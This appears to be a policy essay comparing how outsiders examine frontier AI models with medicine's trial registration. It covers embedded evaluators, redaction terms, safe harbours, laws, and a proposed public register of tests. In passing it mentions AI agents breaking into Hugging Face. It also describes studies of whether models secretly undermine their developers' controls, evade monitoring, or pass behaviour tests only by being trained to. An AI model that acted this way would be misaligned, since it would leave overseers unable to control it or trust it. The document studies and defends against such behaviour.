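The number of journals acting together also mattered. The editors who required registration in 2005 ran most of the journals where a company would want to publish a large trial, and registrations rose by nearly three-quarters within months. JAMA acted alone when it introduced its rule on statisticians the same year, so companies could send their trials to the New England Journal of Medicine instead.

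## The terms on which outsiders examine frontier models today

A frontier developer that refuses outside testing usually loses much less than a drug company that refuses to register its trials. Outsiders who examine a developer's unreleased models or private safety records mostly do so under contracts that the developer offered, and the few laws and codes on the subject require little. Most of these terms are less than eighteen months old, and nobody has measured their effects as researchers have for trial registration, so the best evidence for now is the wording of the terms.

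### From company approval to embedded evaluators

A year ago, OpenAI's outside testers needed its written approval to publish their research, according to contract excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Unless OpenAI agreed otherwise, they also had to keep secret the terms of the contract and anything they discovered using a model that was not yet public.

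Most of the American medical schools surveyed by Mello and colleagues said they would not let a drug company veto publication. OpenAI said it reviewed testers' work for confidentiality and accuracy, and it approved several reports, including METR's on GPT-5. It offered to pay all its testers and never made payment depend on their findings.

Companies began to promise much more in September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier company to accept embedded evaluators, which are outside organisations whose staff work inside the company with access to its internal systems. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess models during training. Anthropic pledged to give evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" whether or not its competitors did (Gyges, 2026,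 *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as the company's own risk assessors do. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies models' inner workings).

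| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic: six people | Anthropic's models and safety practices | Its findings, except material that Anthropic places in agreed categories of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI: six people for four months | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |
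| Transluce at OpenAI: six weeks from early December | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and similar faults | One report, subject to redaction, with nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| METR at OpenAI: the first of two planned assessments | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success | Its findings, subject to redaction |
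| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Findings as the work goes on, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

These terms are clearly better than a veto. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce has editorial control over its report. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings either, although it decides which passages fall into the sensitive categories.

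Money is a smaller issue in some of these agreements than it was in drug trials. Transluce is taking no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. METR took no payment for the assessment of Anthropic it published in November. But OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can reject people over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Although these grounds are sensible, they give OpenAI a say in who examines it.

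OpenAI also has some control over when findings are published. It receives Transluce's report before release, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides for "responsible disclosure periods" before publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already listed time to fix problems among its seven principles for outside assessors. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding that a safety claim was wrong, because the public is relying on that claim in the meantime.

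### How narrow the OpenAI assessments are

OpenAI's evaluators have much less access than its employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal Slack. Apollo's team can speak freely only to employees OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

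Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator that reads only the documents it requests will probably miss problems it did not know to ask about. The approved list could also deter staff from raising concerns privately, especially after OpenAI dismissed METR's technical contact in a dispute over what he had shared.

According to NPR, OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

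Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners, but thought the agreements fell well short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself said its access was not comparable to an employee's.

Apollo's criticism is more serious because Apollo is doing the assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo thinks the limits leave it too little scope for the assessment to be credible. According to Alex Meinke, who leads Apollo's research, OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The researchers at Nightingale thought Apollo might be unable to reach a definite answer.

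METR's agreement with OpenAI has a similar limit. Mowshowitz quotes terms under which METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within the selected training run. That run is OpenAI's largest of its kind, so it is a reasonable place to start, but studying it cannot show whether misbehaviour is more common in other runs. A drug company could likewise give an academic complete freedom to analyse one of its trials without revealing how the others turned out.

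### Apollo's right to say what it could not check

Apollo must leave some things out of its reports, but it can tell readers that it has done so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Apollo can describe the conditions it worked under, list questions it could not assess, and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

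Under a separate rule for conversations, Apollo can publish what it is told only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer says that a monitoring system was off for three weeks, Apollo might be able to establish this from the system's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions, but cannot repeat what the engineer said.

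The theory of disclosure suggests why this right is valuable. Silence is hard to interpret when readers don't know whether evidence exists, and a notice of withheld evidence removes that doubt. Suppose the private evidence is alarming in 20% of assessments, and a company withholds it 80% of the time when it is alarming and 40% of the time when it is harmless but commercially sensitive. A reader who learns that the company withheld something important should then raise their estimate of the chance that it is alarming from 20% to 33%. If the company withheld both kinds equally often, the estimate would stay at 20%.

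The notice therefore helps most when readers know how the company decides what to withhold. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. If several evaluators did this for a few years, readers could see whether refusals clustered around particular subjects.

Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about that model, and a notice cannot fix this restriction. The internal model may well be the most capable one Transluce's staff see. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can act on them, but customers and other researchers will not find out if OpenAI's tests fail badly on the internal model.

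### The evaluators' own minimum conditions

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and the chief executive of Transluce. Evaluators stand to gain from more access and funding, so the letter is partly a negotiating position. But its five conditions are a useful standard for comparison because the signatories published them before OpenAI's agreements:

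- Evaluators should be independent, control what they write, and have no other significant business with the developer or pay that depends on their findings.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board. The redaction process should have a time limit and protect only critical interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
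- Companies should not punish unflattering findings, and evaluators should have funding that survives them.
- Access should match that of senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI does well on the number of outside organisations involved, and Transluce can also take complaints directly to the board committee. But the redaction terms are looser than the signatories wanted, because Transluce's agreement allows redaction of intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could describe nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees. Anthropic comes closer than OpenAI to what the signatories wanted on access, since METR's staff have much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.

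*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, by researchers at the AI policy think tank GovAI, recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. The assessments would start with three subjects: how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether the models behave as intended. A six-week visit is far from continuous, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller one in early 2027. OpenAI's four assessments cover monitoring and behaviour, but none is mainly about agents' permissions.

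GovAI wants evaluators to work on site because many of the risks depend on how a company uses its models before release. An outsider with only API access cannot find out whether an internal agent has permission to change the code that monitors it.

### Are these evaluators independent?

Gyges argues that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed the ties, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI company employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside.

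Social ties probably make criticism harder, but they have not prevented it. METR rejected part of Anthropic's reasoning in May and disagreed about the company's warning threshold in November. Gyges has a stronger argument about authority. Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American bank regulators station inside large banks. But a bank cannot ask its examiners to leave, and the examiners can call on a regulator with the power to fine or restrict the bank.

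Business ties seem more worrying in two other cases. On the day the evaluators published their letter, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm Accenture would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Accenture helps companies adopt AI, and in December 2025 it launched a joint group with Anthropic to sell work based on Claude. A report that Claude was unsafe would hurt Accenture's sales. This looks like the kind of commercial relationship that the letter's signatories wanted to exclude.

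Goodfire will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles ordinary contract work. The work could make the models safer, but it is not an audit. Mowshowitz also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

Even unpaid evaluators have a reason to keep developers happy, because access to unreleased models brings them attention, donors and recruits, and the developer decides whether to renew it. Contract research organisations in medicine have a similar reason to please their clients. Granting access for a fixed term of several years, which the developer could end early only for a security breach, would reduce this pressure.

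### Levels of access and standards for reporting

"Access" to a model can mean very different things. In January 2026, researchers proposed a scale with three levels. At the lowest level, evaluators can prompt the model and read its answers but learn little else about it. The middle level gives them a partial view of the model's workings and substantial background information. The top level gives them white-box access and comprehensive information. The researchers recommend the top level for models that show a sudden jump in ability or whose release depends on the test results.

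Some evaluators, such as METR in its November report on Anthropic, would rate high on this scale for access to information but low for access to the model. Rating the two kinds of access separately would describe such cases better and help readers understand what a line such as "tested by an external evaluator" in a system card means.

Reporting standards cover what developers write after testing. In 2025, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM, a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. A report that follows it explains what danger the test represents, how the testers scored answers, how hard they tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how people did on the same questions. It is similar to medicine's CONSORT guideline for reporting trials. STREAM makes published tests easier to judge, but it cannot reveal a test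 that the developer left out.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers and colleagues published in December 2025, scores companies out of 100 for disclosure. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had changed which companies they scored and which questions they used, so the fall overstates how much any one company's behaviour changed.

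The index covers many subjects besides safety evidence, so a high score does not mean that a developer has disclosed that evidence. For example, Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives OpenAI a point for naming the program that collects its training data from the web and explaining how website owners can block it.

Access and reporting will not help much if nobody knows how to test the claim. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about loss of control that an auditor could verify or falsify. A model may do well on a company's tests of good behaviour only because training taught it to pass them. If experts do not agree on the right method, one evaluator's private verdict is weak evidence, and other researchers need to see the data.

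Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. Apollo has four such claims to test at OpenAI: training did not reward models for undermining their controls, strong tests do not provoke models to do so, models have not attempted it during internal use, and any reasoning behind such behaviour would be detectable. These claims are much easier to investigate than "the risk is low", although the third would be hard to prove because a successful attempt might leave no trace.

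### Promises not to punish testers

For researchers without an agreement, a developer's terms of service may forbid attempts to get past its safeguards, which safety research often requires. The developer can close a researcher's account and might threaten to sue.

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two protections, and more than 300 people signed a letter supporting them. Under a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find. Under a technical safe harbour, it also promises not to suspend their accounts. The technical safe harbour may matter more, because a company can close an account in minutes at no expense.

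American law only partly protects outside researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. The policy may not cover testing whether a chatbot deceives its users, which is not obviously security research, and it does not stop a company from suing.

Testers also have duties under AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for outside evaluations, which requires them to publish a responsible disclosure policy. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which is consistent with AEF-1, Transluce warns a developer in advance about a security flaw that attackers could exploit and that has a feasible technical fix. It treats most other faults in a model's behaviour separately, because few of them can be exploited immediately and secrecy would mainly protect the developer's reputation.

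A safe harbour would have helped the San Francisco researchers whom Immune Response pursued over its AIDS vaccine, but it would not have given them the missing data. It also does not help researchers when a developer has secretly limited or withdrawn the model they are studying.

### What laws and codes require

| Rule | What it requires about outside examination | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
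| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside tests of models that pose the gravest risks, with exceptions, and free access for some evaluators after release | Voluntary to sign; the European Commission has been able to enforce the underlying law since 2 August 2026 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Companies work with outside auditors or evaluators | A pledge by the companies that signed |
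| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state | Signed in December 2025; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |

The European code requires the most of companies. A company that has signed it must get qualified outsiders to test a model for severe risks before release. The company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if it looked for suitable evaluators early enough and found none. After release, it must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, to the model's written reasoning, and to a version with as few safeguards as possible.

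The code also includes a safe harbour. A company may not sue these evaluators or cut off their access for testing in good faith, and its disclosure rules generally may not delay publication by more than 30 business days. No other rule in the table limits how long a company can delay publication.

The code has two large gaps. The first is that "adequate" is vague and the company sets the criteria for choosing evaluators, though it must publish them. The second is that companies can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. A company that does not sign must still meet the EU AI Act's requirements another way, and the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. These powers are the closest that any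 of these rules comes to giving AI a regulator like the FDA.

The White House accord commits companies to much less. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to partner with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI has presented its four agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. If it is true, a company can keep the pledge with assessments that one of its evaluators considers too narrow to be credible.

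California requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, follow it, and explain any major change within 30 days. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise the assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

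The same law protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with power to investigate. It does not cover reports to outside evaluators such as METR or Apollo. Adding approved embedded evaluators to the list would be a small change, and it would protect these employees when they report dangers to those evaluators.

New York's law is similar to California's but gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. It also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Neither state requires an independent audit or gives researchers a right to test a model.

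### Which of medicine's remedies have an AI counterpart

| Remedy in medicine | Closest counterpart for frontier models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator analyses the data before approving a drug | The European Commission's power to evaluate models | Developers do not need its approval to release a model |
| Sponsors register trials before they begin | Apollo's four published claims | They cover Apollo's work, not OpenAI's own tests |
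| Sponsors must report results by a deadline | The summaries that California requires at release | The developer selects and summarises the evidence |
| Outsiders can obtain study reports and patient data | Embedded evaluators | The developer decides who gets in and what to redact |
| An academic statistician repeats the analysis | METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | No journal or regulator insists on it |
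| A public database lists payments to doctors | Evaluators' own statements about conflicts of interest | No outside body checks them |
| Governments fund trials that companies avoid | Tests by the UK AI Security Institute and the American CAISI | They need the developer's help to test unreleased models |

AI's counterparts to medicine's remedies are strongest for access to documents, where the evidence from medicine is a few persuasive cases, and weakest for registration and regulatory review, where that evidence is better. One would expect this pattern if companies were choosing the remedies, because they can easily narrow or withdraw access for outsiders they have selected, while a public register would permanently record tests that went badly.

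### A public register of safety tests

Apollo and Transluce each announced what they plan to examine before publishing any results, which serves part of the purpose of a clinical trial register. If Apollo's final reports omit one of its four claims, anyone can notice. Nothing similar exists for the hundreds of tests that developers run themselves.

A register could list each planned test, the model version, the number of attempts, the surrounding software and the result that would count as a failure. To keep dangerous questions secret, the developer could publish a cryptographic hash instead of the test file. The hash is a short string of characters calculated from the file. Any change to the file would produce a different string, so an auditor who saw the file later could confirm that the developer had not altered it.

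A hash proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that the developer waited until then to run the test. Embedded evaluators could compare the register with the company's computer logs and report how many relevant tests the company had run, without revealing their contents. Readers could then take into account how many attempts the company had made when it published a pass.

Developers would reasonably object that they test models constantly during training and change their methods as they learn. Registering every automated check would create too many entries for readers to sort through and slow useful work. The duty to register could be limited to tests that a developer cites in a safety claim or uses to decide on a release. Developers could leave exploratory tests unregistered if they labelled them as exploratory, as medical researchers are supposed to do.

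A register of tests also needs a rule that every result be reported. In Europe, companies that sign the code send the EU's AI Office a detailed report on each model, but the public gets at most a summary. Officials may therefore know about a bad result long before the public does, as the FDA did with Vioxx and paroxetine. Publicly listing each registered test as passed, failed or withheld would reveal very little about how to build a model.

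### Academics and independent money

Embedded evaluators come from a few organisations that developers choose. The AI Evaluator Forum letter says that embedding should complement broader access for independent researchers, not replace it. METR and Apollo concentrate on catastrophic risks from AI systems themselves, whereas economists or paediatricians would ask different questions.

Europe's law on online platforms offers a model for wider access. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply to a national regulator for non-public data from the largest platforms to study risks to society. The regulator decides who qualifies, and applicants must be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A platform can object that sharing the data would endanger security or trade secrets, but must then suggest another way to provide it. Lawmakers could apply the same procedure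 to frontier models, with the AI Office or a national institute choosing the researchers.

Independent access also costs money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, or about $400 million a year combined if spread evenly. Assuming each evaluator costs $500,000 a year, that would pay for 800 people, compared with METR's six. But Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and as long as companies pay evaluators directly, they can choose which ones to fund.

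Drug regulation offers a partial model for funding evaluators of frontier models. Since 1992, drug companies have paid legally required fees when they apply to the FDA for approval. Some critics think this makes the agency too eager to please them, but a company cannot withhold the fee because it dislikes a reviewer. A similar levy on frontier developers could pay for evaluators assigned by a public body. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

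Public computing would help with other research. California's law set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, and the group's report is due by 1 January 2027. Such a cluster could run open-weight models but would not give academics access to closed ones.

### Secrets and secure access

Developers have good reasons to limit who can examine their models. A stolen copy of a frontier model would give the thief its abilities without its safeguards, and each additional person with access makes theft or an accidental leak somewhat more likely. Details of how a company trains its models could also help a less careful rival catch up.

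These reasons justify controls on how outsiders work, and evaluators have largely accepted them. Transluce's staff will work on OpenAI's premises and use OpenAI's devices. GovAI argues that embedding evaluators in a company allows deeper access with stronger security than outside testing. Security is a weaker reason to stop evaluators already working on site from interviewing employees.

Academics could use similar arrangements remotely. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project funded by the US National Science Foundation, lets researchers run experiments on large open-weight models and study their internal activity without downloading them. A developer could offer the same service for a closed model. The researcher would submit a program, and the company would run it on its own computers and return the measurements but not the model's parameters. The company would still see every experiment,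 so researchers who do not want to reveal their ideas might need an evaluator or public institute to operate the system.

Trade secrets justify limiting publication, but not withholding the evidence from every public body. FDA staff routinely read drug companies' secrets, and commit a crime if they disclose them. No comparable arrangement applied when the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic on 27 November about METR's heavily redacted report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the full report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

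Sending the full text to a parliamentary committee carries a real risk of leaks. A second evaluator working on Anthropic's premises would add much less risk and could report whether it reached the same conclusion from the same evidence. Experts could then learn whether METR's judgment was unusual without the public seeing the redacted pages.

Redactions could also expire. Some of the 2025 contract terms that OpenAI published ended confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. If models keep improving at their current rate, much of what would help a rival today will be obsolete sooner than that. A public body could review each redaction after a year and require the company to justify any it wanted to keep. The review would come too late to inform the decision to release a particular model, but it would show whether the company had been redacting useful secrets or embarrassing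 results.
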